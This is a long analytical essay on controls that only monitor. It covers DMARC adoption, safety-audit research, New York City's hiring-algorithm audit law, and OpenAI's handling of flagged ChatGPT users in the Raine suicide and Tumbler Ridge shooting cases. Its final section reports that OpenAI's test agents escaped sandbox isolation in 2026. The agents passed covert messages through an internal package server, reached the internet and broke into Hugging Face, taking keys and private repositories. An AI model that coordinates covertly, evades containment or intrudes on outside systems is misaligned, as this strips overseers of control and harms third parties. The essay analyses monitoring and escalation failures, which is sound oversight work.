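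Comparing two snapshots has a similar weakness. In 2017 only about 46,000 popular domains had any DMARC record, so at least three-quarters of the 193,000 with an enforcing policy in 2026 must have had no record in 2017 or been outside that year's list. The two totals don't show how many of these domains spent time at `none`, or for how long.

Of these studies, only *Complex Security Policy?* followed the same sites from report-only mode onward. Its best estimate is that 48% went on to enforce some policy and 29% enforced the kind they had tested. These figures apply to popular sites using one difficult standard up to 2018. The Google study, the Web Almanac's figures and the DMARC figures in the table are counts at a single point in time. Helme has repeated the website count for more than a decade, but the list of popular sites changes between crawls, so the counts don't follow a fixed set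 of sites.

A better study of DMARC would start with every domain that published `none` in a given month and record when each one changed its policy. It would treat domains still at `none` on the last day of the study as unfinished cases, since some would move later. The daily data from Helme's crawler are public, so at least part of this work should be possible with existing records.

Such a study could also test the effect of the federal deadline more fairly by comparing federal agencies with state and local governments rather than ordinary companies. Agencies differ from companies in other ways that could affect the result. They are attractive targets for impersonation, they don't lose sales when a newsletter goes missing, and a department above them can give them orders about security. The Center for Internet Security urged its members, many of them state and local governments, to follow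 the federal directive voluntarily, and CISA's *Enhance Email & Web Security* later presented the same steps, including `reject`, as recommendations. If federal domains moved from `none` to `reject` much faster than state domains that had started at about the same time, the deadline would be the most likely reason.

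## Safety audits and New York City's hiring-algorithm law: controls that exist on paper

A web scanner that checks only whether a site has a Content Security Policy will pass a policy that blocks nothing, and safety auditors can make the same mistake. An auditor who asks whether a factory has a procedure for cutting the power to a machine before repairs may be shown the written procedure, a list of workers trained on it and a year's worth of signed permits, even if mechanics routinely work on machines that still have power. To find out whether they do, the auditor would have to go to a machine under repair and press the start button.

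Software companies often hire accountants to examine their security controls. In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the accountants assess whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. A Type 2 report is much more informative, but a monitoring-only control can pass the test. If the company describes the control as "the system logs unauthorized deletions and alerts the security team", the control works as described whenever it logs a deletion and sends an alert, even if the files are gone.

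### Why organizations build paper controls

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to many other areas, including hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not watch all this work, so they examined each organization's system for checking itself, which Power calls the "control of control". This required records, so organizations produced them. Power argued that many audits mainly produce comfort, and that when an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing works.

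Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. People can start working to satisfy the audit, as when nurses spend their shift filling in forms. Or the audit can be almost entirely separate from the work, which Power calls decoupling, a term from organization theory.

The term comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them. A company with a safety department looks responsible to insurers and regulators whether or not the department prevents accidents. But formal rules often conflict with each other and with the work, so managers who enforced all of them literally would get less done. Instead, managers keep the rules separate from the work by not inspecting too closely and by trusting that people are doing their jobs properly, which doesn't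 require anyone to lie.

A monitoring-only control is unusually easy to decouple from practice because nobody has to change how they work. A company can show customers a monitoring dashboard while its engineers carry on as before.

The theory is hard to test because almost any gap between rules and practice fits it. Some gaps are also harmless or useful, as when a nurse skips a form to reach a patient sooner. The theory also does not fit every case. NASA's engineers took their O-ring reviews seriously and changed their minds about what was safe based on them, so the reviews were closely tied to the work but still failed to stop a launch.

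### Studies of failed and superficial audits

After an accident, investigators often complain that earlier audits were poor. To find out what investigators mean by this, the safety researchers Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analyzed the counterfactuals in their reports, which are statements about what should have happened. For example, if an investigator writes that the auditors should have tested a valve, this implies that a better audit would have included that test.

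Accident reports help explain how audits fail, but they are a poor source on how often they fail. When an auditor finds a faulty valve and the company replaces it, there is no accident to investigate. Investigators also know which valve failed, whereas the auditor had to choose which of hundreds to check.

The same researchers avoided that problem in *Audit masquerade* (2024) by studying what auditors find and what they tell organizations to correct. This is sensible because an audit that leads only to a new form has changed only the paperwork. Peter Bateman, in the New Zealand safety magazine *Safeguard*, summarizes Hutchinson as concluding that the audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and that they provided comfort more than they found serious problems.

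Finding only minor faults does not prove that an audit was superficial, because a careful auditor would find the same at a safe site. To tell a superficial audit from a careful one, someone would have to inspect the same sites independently and check whether the auditors had missed serious hazards. New York State's auditors did something close to this in the hiring-law case below.

In *Weighing the Pig Never Made It Heavier* (2011), Verna Blewett and Valerie O'Keeffe list several weaknesses in audits of safety management systems, including paperwork for its own sake, problems with scoring, and auditors who lack independence or competence. Scores cause trouble because a site can get 95% and lose the other 5% on a fire pump that doesn't start. Managers whose bonuses depend on the score also have a reason to argue about marks instead of fixing the pump.

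*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on auditor independence from a study of factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. So an audit can change what an organization does, at least when the auditor measures something physical and does not depend on the organization for the next contract.

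### Audits that found real faults

In 2026 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, examined the state's domestic violence hotline. According to The Post-Journal's *Comptroller raises issues domestic violence hotline* (2026), the auditors made 25 test calls. They also sent 20 text messages, and Newsday reported that three got no answer and six more were answered after the 30 seconds the contract allowed. The auditors then checked the call logs and found that 170 of 2,814 calls in a 60-day period, about 6%, had not connected. An auditor who read only the contract would have found the 30-second limit but not these failures.

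Even a small test like this one is fairly good at detecting failures. If 6% of calls fail at random, 25 test calls have a 79% chance of including at least one failure. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported the Comptroller's statement that the agency had acted on the recommendations, although auditors have an interest in saying so.

Another of the Comptroller's audits examined how the state handled complaints under New York's Do Not Call law, which bans unwanted sales calls. Residents made more than 400,000 complaints a year in 2016 and 2017. Associated Press' *Audit* (2018) reported that officials had referred only two complaints from those years for enforcement, and that fines had fallen from $1.9 million to $44,000. The state was collecting a very large number of reported violations and doing almost nothing with them. A single company can generate thousands of complaints, so the two cases may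 have addressed more than two people's complaints, but the fall in fines makes it unlikely that they covered much of the problem.

The auditors in these two cases tried the service themselves or compared the number of violations with the number of actions taken. They also worked for a separate office, which the agencies could not replace with a more agreeable one.

HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, makes a broader case for formal systems. It says harm fell greatly in aviation, nuclear power and rail after organizations built safety management into their operations and regulators made it compulsory. This is evidence that formal structure isn't always for show, but it doesn't isolate the effect of auditing, because those industries also installed equipment such as automatic brakes. HSSIB itself says that checks have to establish whether controls work, not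 just reassure people.

### What New York's hiring law requires

New York City has tried to use audits to control an algorithm. Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants, and such software can favor one group over another. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers what it calls automated employment decision tools, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses such a tool for hiring or promotion has to do three things:

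- hire an independent auditor each year to test the tool for race and sex bias
- post a summary of the latest results on its website
- tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor's main calculation is simple:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is reason to investigate possible discrimination.

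Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer may not use a covered tool without an audit, but if the audit finds a ratio of 0.3, the employer can post the result and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but somebody has to bring a case under them. Local Law 144 is therefore a monitoring-only control on bias, because it requires employers to audit and disclose but not to correct what the audit finds.

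The law also leaves much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Employers usually rent the software from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors can normally see how it works inside.

The employer also decides whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a score and an interview each count for 40% of the decision, the tool can fall outside the law, but a competitor that gives the same software's score a weight of 50% would need an audit. SHRM, a human resources association, reports that the city narrowed the law's scope late in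 the drafting. The narrower scope is defensible because it encourages employers to rely less on the score, but outsiders cannot check the weights.

An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. The law's text does not specify whether each applicant or each job posting counts as a separate violation, so the maximum penalty is unclear.

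### 18 audit reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how many employers had posted the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then found two more audit reports by checking the students' findings and writing to the employers.

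| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The top row is a better guide to compliance because it leaves out the 124 employers that had no openings in the city when the students looked. News reports usually quote the bottom row, which includes them, and SHRM describes all 391 as New York City employers. In both rows, about 5% of employers had posted an audit report. Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

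This does not mean that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some used no such software, and others had decided that theirs was outside the definition. Some may have sent the notice only to applicants, and the students did not apply. When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has violated the law or has nothing to post, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could therefore count only the employers that complied. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

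The employers' replies suggest that much depended on the definition. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) likewise reported that the city's strict definition had let most employers reach that conclusion.

The audits that employers posted looked good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. The ratios are not all independent, since several employers posted the same vendor's report and only 13 reports were distinct. But Wright and colleagues report that, in the experience of auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. They also report that several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

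Not posting the audit would be rational for an employer with bad results. Posting a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, while withholding it risks only the city's fine. If the chance of being fined in a given year is 1%, the expected cost of a single year-long violation is at most about $5,500. The employers whose tools most needed attention therefore had the strongest reason not to post their results.

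The law had some effect. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. More audits appeared later, and Gerchick, Metaxa and colleagues (2025) collected 116 that employers and vendors had made public by early November 2024. That total is not comparable with the 18 reports above, because one report can contain several audits, but it is still small for a city with many thousands of employers.

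### The state's audit of the city

Enforcement of Local Law 144 depends mainly on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, but rejected applicants usually don't know whether software was involved, let alone how much weight it had. The department received very few complaints.

In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The low number of complaints was therefore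 very weak evidence that employers were complying.

The department also reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the bias auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one potential violation, and the department might have cleared some of the 17 after a full investigation. But a gap that large is hard to explain by differences of judgment. The department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or the help available from the city's technology office.

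Both reviews covered only employers that had published audits, because the 32 companies came from lists of such employers that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Even the state's stricter review therefore can't show how many employers used a biased tool and posted nothing.

Accounts differ on whether the law let the department investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that it did not. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department reviewed 32 companies without starting from complaints, which suggests that it had at least some power to act.

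The department replied that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints, which is reasonable for a city agency with many laws to enforce. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this claim is weak because most of the test complaints had been misrouted and the department's reviewers had missed most of the problems the state found.

### What the city has changed since

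The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, more use of the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. It therefore agreed to improve how it handles complaints, but not to look much harder for violations by employers nobody complains about.

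A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and put Sam Levine, a former senior federal consumer protection official, in charge of the department. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and early priorities that include algorithmic decision-making. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasized enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

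These changes make enforcement more likely, but a budget doesn't show that the department has fined anyone. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described "quiet enforcement activity" in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* and warned that it could pick up if the department carried out the recommendations. Law firms and consultants have a commercial reason to tell employers that a crackdown is coming. Better measures of enforcement would be the number of employers the department has investigated without a complaint and the number it has made to post an audit or stop using a tool.

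### What to ask about a monitoring-only AI control

An auditor examining a control that logs an AI agent's violations should begin with the unresolved ones. The company should be able to list the date, severity and person responsible for each. A violation should be marked closed only if somebody has fixed the cause or stopped the activity. The O-ring problem was marked closed in NASA's tracking system five days before *Challenger* launched, while engineers were still working on a fix.

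The auditor should also ask how long the company took to act, but an average can be badly misleading. Suppose the control logs 100 violations, and engineers fix 60 of them in an average of two days but do nothing about the other 40 for a year. If the company averages only the cases it fixed, it can truthfully report a response time of two days. It would be harder to make the company look good using the share of all violations that led to action within a week, which can't be above 60% in this example.

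Then the auditor should test the control. In a copy of the company's system, the auditor can have an agent try to delete decoy files against the rules and see whether the files survive. If the control only alerts people, the auditor should run the test without warning the reviewers and time how long they take to stop the agent. If the company says it can switch to blocking whenever it needs to, the auditor should ask it to do so in the copy and repeat the test. Others who assess AI companies from outside can also test controls instead of only reading about them.

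A few successful tests are not enough for a control that guards against serious harm. A control that blocks all of 20 planted deletions could still miss as many as one in seven. An auditor would need about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a control that misses 1% of violations. A program can run 300 deletions in an afternoon, but they need to vary enough to resemble what agents really do.

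The auditor should also sample actions that the control did *not* flag. A review of only flagged actions has the same blind spot as the two reviews of New York employers, because violations that the control missed are not in the log.

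## Chatbot conversations flagged for self-harm or violence

New York's hiring law lets an employer find bias in its software, publish the result and keep using it. Companies that run chatbots similarly have to decide whether to act when their software flags a user who may be suicidal or planning to hurt someone. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has had to defend its decisions in two cases that ended in deaths. In one, a lawsuit alleges that its systems flagged a 16-year-old's messages hundreds of times and never stopped a conversation. In the other, OpenAI closed a user's account but did not tell the police, and about eight months later the user killed eight people.

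### From a score to a response

Chatbot companies check conversations with classifiers, programs that sort text or images into categories. A classifier scores each message by how likely it is to belong in categories such as self-harm and violence, and the company flags any message that scores above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more people in danger, but it also flags more people with harmless reasons to discuss these subjects, such as novelists, nurses and history students.

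OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message can look harmless by itself but worrying as part of a long conversation. Scoring messages one at a time can miss such cases, so the company also tries to detect patterns within and across conversations.

The mildest response to a flag is to record it and do nothing else. The chatbot can also change its answer, by refusing to give instructions or by adding a crisis line number. The company can hand the conversation to another model that it has trained to be more careful, end the session, close the account, or tell somebody outside the company, such as a parent or the police. If the classifier is wrong, a changed answer does the user very little harm but a police visit may do a great deal, so it makes sense to require much better evidence before calling the police.

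At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user (who can appeal) or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which excludes self-harm. When the first of the two cases reached court, Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not refer self-harm conversations to the police, so even a very high score could not have led the company to call them.

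### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* gives unusually detailed figures for what ChatGPT's moderation software recorded, but these are allegations, not court findings.

According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

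About half of the flags had scores of 50% or less, and one such flag is weak grounds for acting. The increase is much stronger evidence because it does not depend on any single score. A rule that sent an account to a human reviewer after ten flags in a week would not have applied to Raine's account in December, but would have sent it for review by April at the latest. The last photograph he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, so a control that assessed each item separately would not have acted on it.

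The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology for analyzing whole conversations, which "would have revealed" that he was in crisis. This wording implies that the company failed to use the technology. The complaint's account of the flags does not name anyone at OpenAI who saw the pattern and ignored it, which would be a more serious charge.

The family's lawyers point out that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics and books. OpenAI can therefore make the chatbot refuse a whole class of requests, and could do the same for requests for information about suicide methods. The comparison is less useful as an argument for ending sessions, because in one of the complaint's examples ChatGPT refuses to make an image but continues the conversation by offering to help with something else.

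In the lawsuit, the family asks for both kinds of control. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they wanted mandatory age checks, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI responded in court that November, saying that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said Raine had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

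The figures from the two sides are compatible. If ChatGPT urged Raine to get help 100 times and then continued the conversation, the control was a warning he could dismiss as easily as a hospital doctor dismisses an alert. The warnings show that OpenAI had not simply ignored the risk, but long before the hundredth one there was good evidence that they were not enough for this user.

No trial has settled any of this. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine case. In August another judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing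 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

State governments are also suing OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, after Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. That charge depends on what the company told the public about its safeguards, so the states may not have to prove what caused any particular death.

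### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students and one was an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and passed it to staff. The Decoder, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police. Some of them thought the posts pointed to real violence, as The Standard also reported. Management decided not to alert the police and closed the account.

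At the time, OpenAI alerted the police about a user only if it saw a credible, imminent risk that the person would seriously injure someone else. It said it had found no credible or imminent plans in her case, according to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

This control closed the account of a user who had broken OpenAI's policy on violence, which many monitoring-only controls would not have done. But closing an account protects the product more than the people the user might attack. It also did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the police investigation made her name public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat violators had missed.

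The attack came about eight months after the flag, so it was not imminent in the ordinary sense in June 2025. The managers may have applied their threshold correctly, in which case the threshold was the problem. Waiting until a threat is imminent makes some sense if somebody keeps watching, but OpenAI closed the account, so it could no longer see what the user wrote there. Any later sign that an attack was near would have had to appear on an account the company did not connect with her, or somewhere else.

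Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts its staff have debated, or how many of those users never hurt anyone. A report in June would have saved lives only if the police had found grounds to act and had acted effectively. But employees did raise the concern at the time. It reached people with the authority to act on it, who decided not to, whereas the warnings about signal SN109 had passed between groups with nobody clearly responsible for them.

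### What changed at OpenAI and in Canada

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, set out the company's changes on February 26 in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases, and that the criteria for a referral are more flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses.

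The stated threshold has barely changed, and in April 2026 OpenAI still described it as an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI has changed how much evidence reviewers need before they conclude that a case meets the threshold, but outsiders can't observe this. A company could loosen that evidence requirement after a tragedy and tighten it a year later without changing its published policy.

O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun several months before the letter. If OpenAI was already using them before February 10, it could have applied them to accounts it had closed earlier, and hers would have qualified. Solomon soon asked for this kind of check. He wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety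 reasons*. This is a good use for a log, because whenever a company changes its threshold, it can apply the new one to old flags instead of waiting for the next dangerous user.

Canadian authorities have mostly responded with requests, investigations and legal action. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that in September British Columbia's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Hayes argues in the policy brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that Canada should regulate consumer chatbots because no Canadian regulator had the power to examine decisions like OpenAI's. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that the province was suing OpenAI in California, but a month later The Canadian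 Press wrote only that the province was pursuing legal options.

The province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its applications' interactions with the shooter. The company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. By the end of October, OpenAI was challenging the order in court.

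### False reports, privacy and silence

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and very few of them will attack anyone, so even an accurate detector would mostly report people who were not planning an attack. If the company wrongly reported one user in 100,000 to the police, that would be 5,000 innocent people for every 500 million users. Some would be writing crime novels, and others would be in a mental health crisis that armed officers at the door could make worse.

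This argument is decisive against sending every flag to the police, but much weaker against reporting a case like Tumbler Ridge, which software had flagged, staff had reviewed and about a dozen people had debated. Real danger is presumably far more common among the few accounts that get that far than among users in general. There were also few referrals. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarizes another Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and some staff pushed for more. Ten times the higher figure would be 300 a year, or less than one a day worldwide.

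In that debate, the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a report to the police can't be taken back. O'Leary's letter also emphasized the privacy of the vast majority who use the product responsibly. But referring a few hundred people to the police would barely affect that majority. They lose more privacy when software scans their messages, and still more when an employee reads them. OpenAI already does both. Privacy is a better reason to limit scanning and human review than to avoid reporting the few users whom reviewers consider dangerous.

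A more troubling version of the privacy argument concerns what governments might do with a reporting channel once it exists. ChatGPT has users worldwide, and some governments treat protest as a threat of violence. A company that regularly reports users under flexible criteria will find it harder to refuse a government that wants to stretch those criteria. Publishing the criteria and the number of reports for each country would make such pressure easier to see but would not remove it.

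Another objection is that people who expect a report will stop talking. A suicidal teenager who thinks ChatGPT will alert a parent may hide suicidal thoughts or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. This would be a serious loss if the conversation was helping. If the Raine family's allegations are right, though, some conversations make things worse, and having fewer of them would be a gain. To learn which effect is larger, a company could switch alerts on for different groups of users at different times, then compare how often users disclose suicidal thoughts and how often they get help with and without alerts.

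Ending a session raises a similar worry because it could leave someone alone at the worst moment. For most users, a chatbot that withholds dangerous information, keeps talking and directs them to a person who can help is probably safer than one that disconnects. OpenAI describes this as its approach, with local crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. But the Raine case raises the question of whether to keep warning a user who has received that advice many times and is still in danger, or to tell someone else.

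Some companies may review fewer conversations if courts punish them for ignoring warning signs they saw but not for failing to look for them. In a suit over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that reviews more conversations will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

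### Parental alerts and the missing referral count

In the fall of 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent link an account to a teenager's. If software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent by e-mail, text message or phone notification. The parent can't read the conversations and receives only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026 the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could receive similar alerts.

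A false alarm sent to a parent usually leads to an awkward talk with a teenager, which is much less harmful than a mistaken police visit, so under the break-even rule OpenAI can send these alerts on weaker evidence. The exception is when the parent is the source of the teenager's distress. Alerts also don't reach parents who have not linked an account, and those parents may know the least about what their children are going through.

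OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of alerts sent or the share that were mistaken. The company does publish other counts in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and in an earlier OpenAI report on government requests:

| What was counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals of violent users to the police (Wall Street Journal, via Inshorts) | Typical year | 15–30 |
| Reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |
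| Emergency requests for user data from authorities | July–December 2025 | 10 |
| Emergency requests for user data from authorities | January–June 2026 | 28 |

The child-safety figure is about 700 reports a day, so OpenAI can clearly report users on a large scale. Reporting possible violence is a different task, because somebody has to predict what a person will do. With apparent child sexual abuse material, American law requires companies to report it when they find it, the material is itself illegal, and software can recognize copies of known images.

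Authorities send OpenAI emergency requests, usually because they already know about a danger. The company disclosed data in response to only one of the ten requests from late 2025. The rise to 28 requests may reflect the attention after Tumbler Ridge or an increase in users.

The only figure for OpenAI's referrals to the police comes from press reports. OpenAI's transparency page doesn't give a count, although O'Leary had written that the company's work with Canada would include transparency about reporting to law enforcement. If the looser criteria have made a difference, referrals should now be well above 30 a year. The public would also need to know how many accounts OpenAI closed for violence and what the police found when they followed up to judge whether the extra referrals were worth making.

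## OpenAI's test agents in 2026: the alerts before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July. The company had an easier choice than it does with ChatGPT users who might be planning violence, because the agents were its own software and it could turn them off without weighing anyone's privacy or calling the police.

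OpenAI described the warnings in a technical report that August. Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a review of the agents' behavior the same day. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

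### Four warnings in eight weeks

The agents in the July tests were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, without direct internet access. It installed software through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. During training runs in May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another on Artifactory. They also found ways to reach the internet through it.

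| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI describes |
| June 27 | A security alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
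| July 5 | A second alert, after heavy agent activity had crashed Artifactory. Responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weakness. Testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A third alert, about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They obtained passwords and keys for its live systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence that its agents were involved on July 20. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

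### Why the safeguards were off

OpenAI's public products use classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. The company left these off for ExploitGym because testing with them on would measure the classifier as well as the model, and could make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so underestimating its abilities could put the public at risk. This is a good reason to remove a control that stops a model from hacking its assigned target.

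It is not a good reason to remove the other protections. OpenAI's products also give agents written instructions to stay within bounds and run them inside software that limits what they do. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that adding these protections could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But the instructions might make an agent try less hard at the assigned task, so OpenAI would have to check that they didn't distort the scores.

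A monitor that only reads transcripts does not affect an agent's score. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the tests involved. Even a monitoring-only control would have been an improvement there.

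OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and on training runs for its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. Monitoring everything takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the expanded system's use at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. But it was odd to save computing power by monitoring a hacking test less closely when the usual safeguards were off.

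OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But those monitors may include improvements OpenAI made during its investigation, when it already knew what kind of behavior to look for. A page would also have made little difference if the staff who received it had responded as they did on June 27.

### Who could have stopped the tests?

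OpenAI's monitoring was clearly inadequate, as Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but people at OpenAI knew about the message board well before the intrusion.

OpenAI does not identify the team that noticed the agents' behavior in late May, or say whom the team told and whether it could have halted a training run. The company now plans to define which behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. The team in May probably had no clear rule requiring it to report what it saw.

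On June 27, responders investigated an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network addresses for a way to connect. They traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

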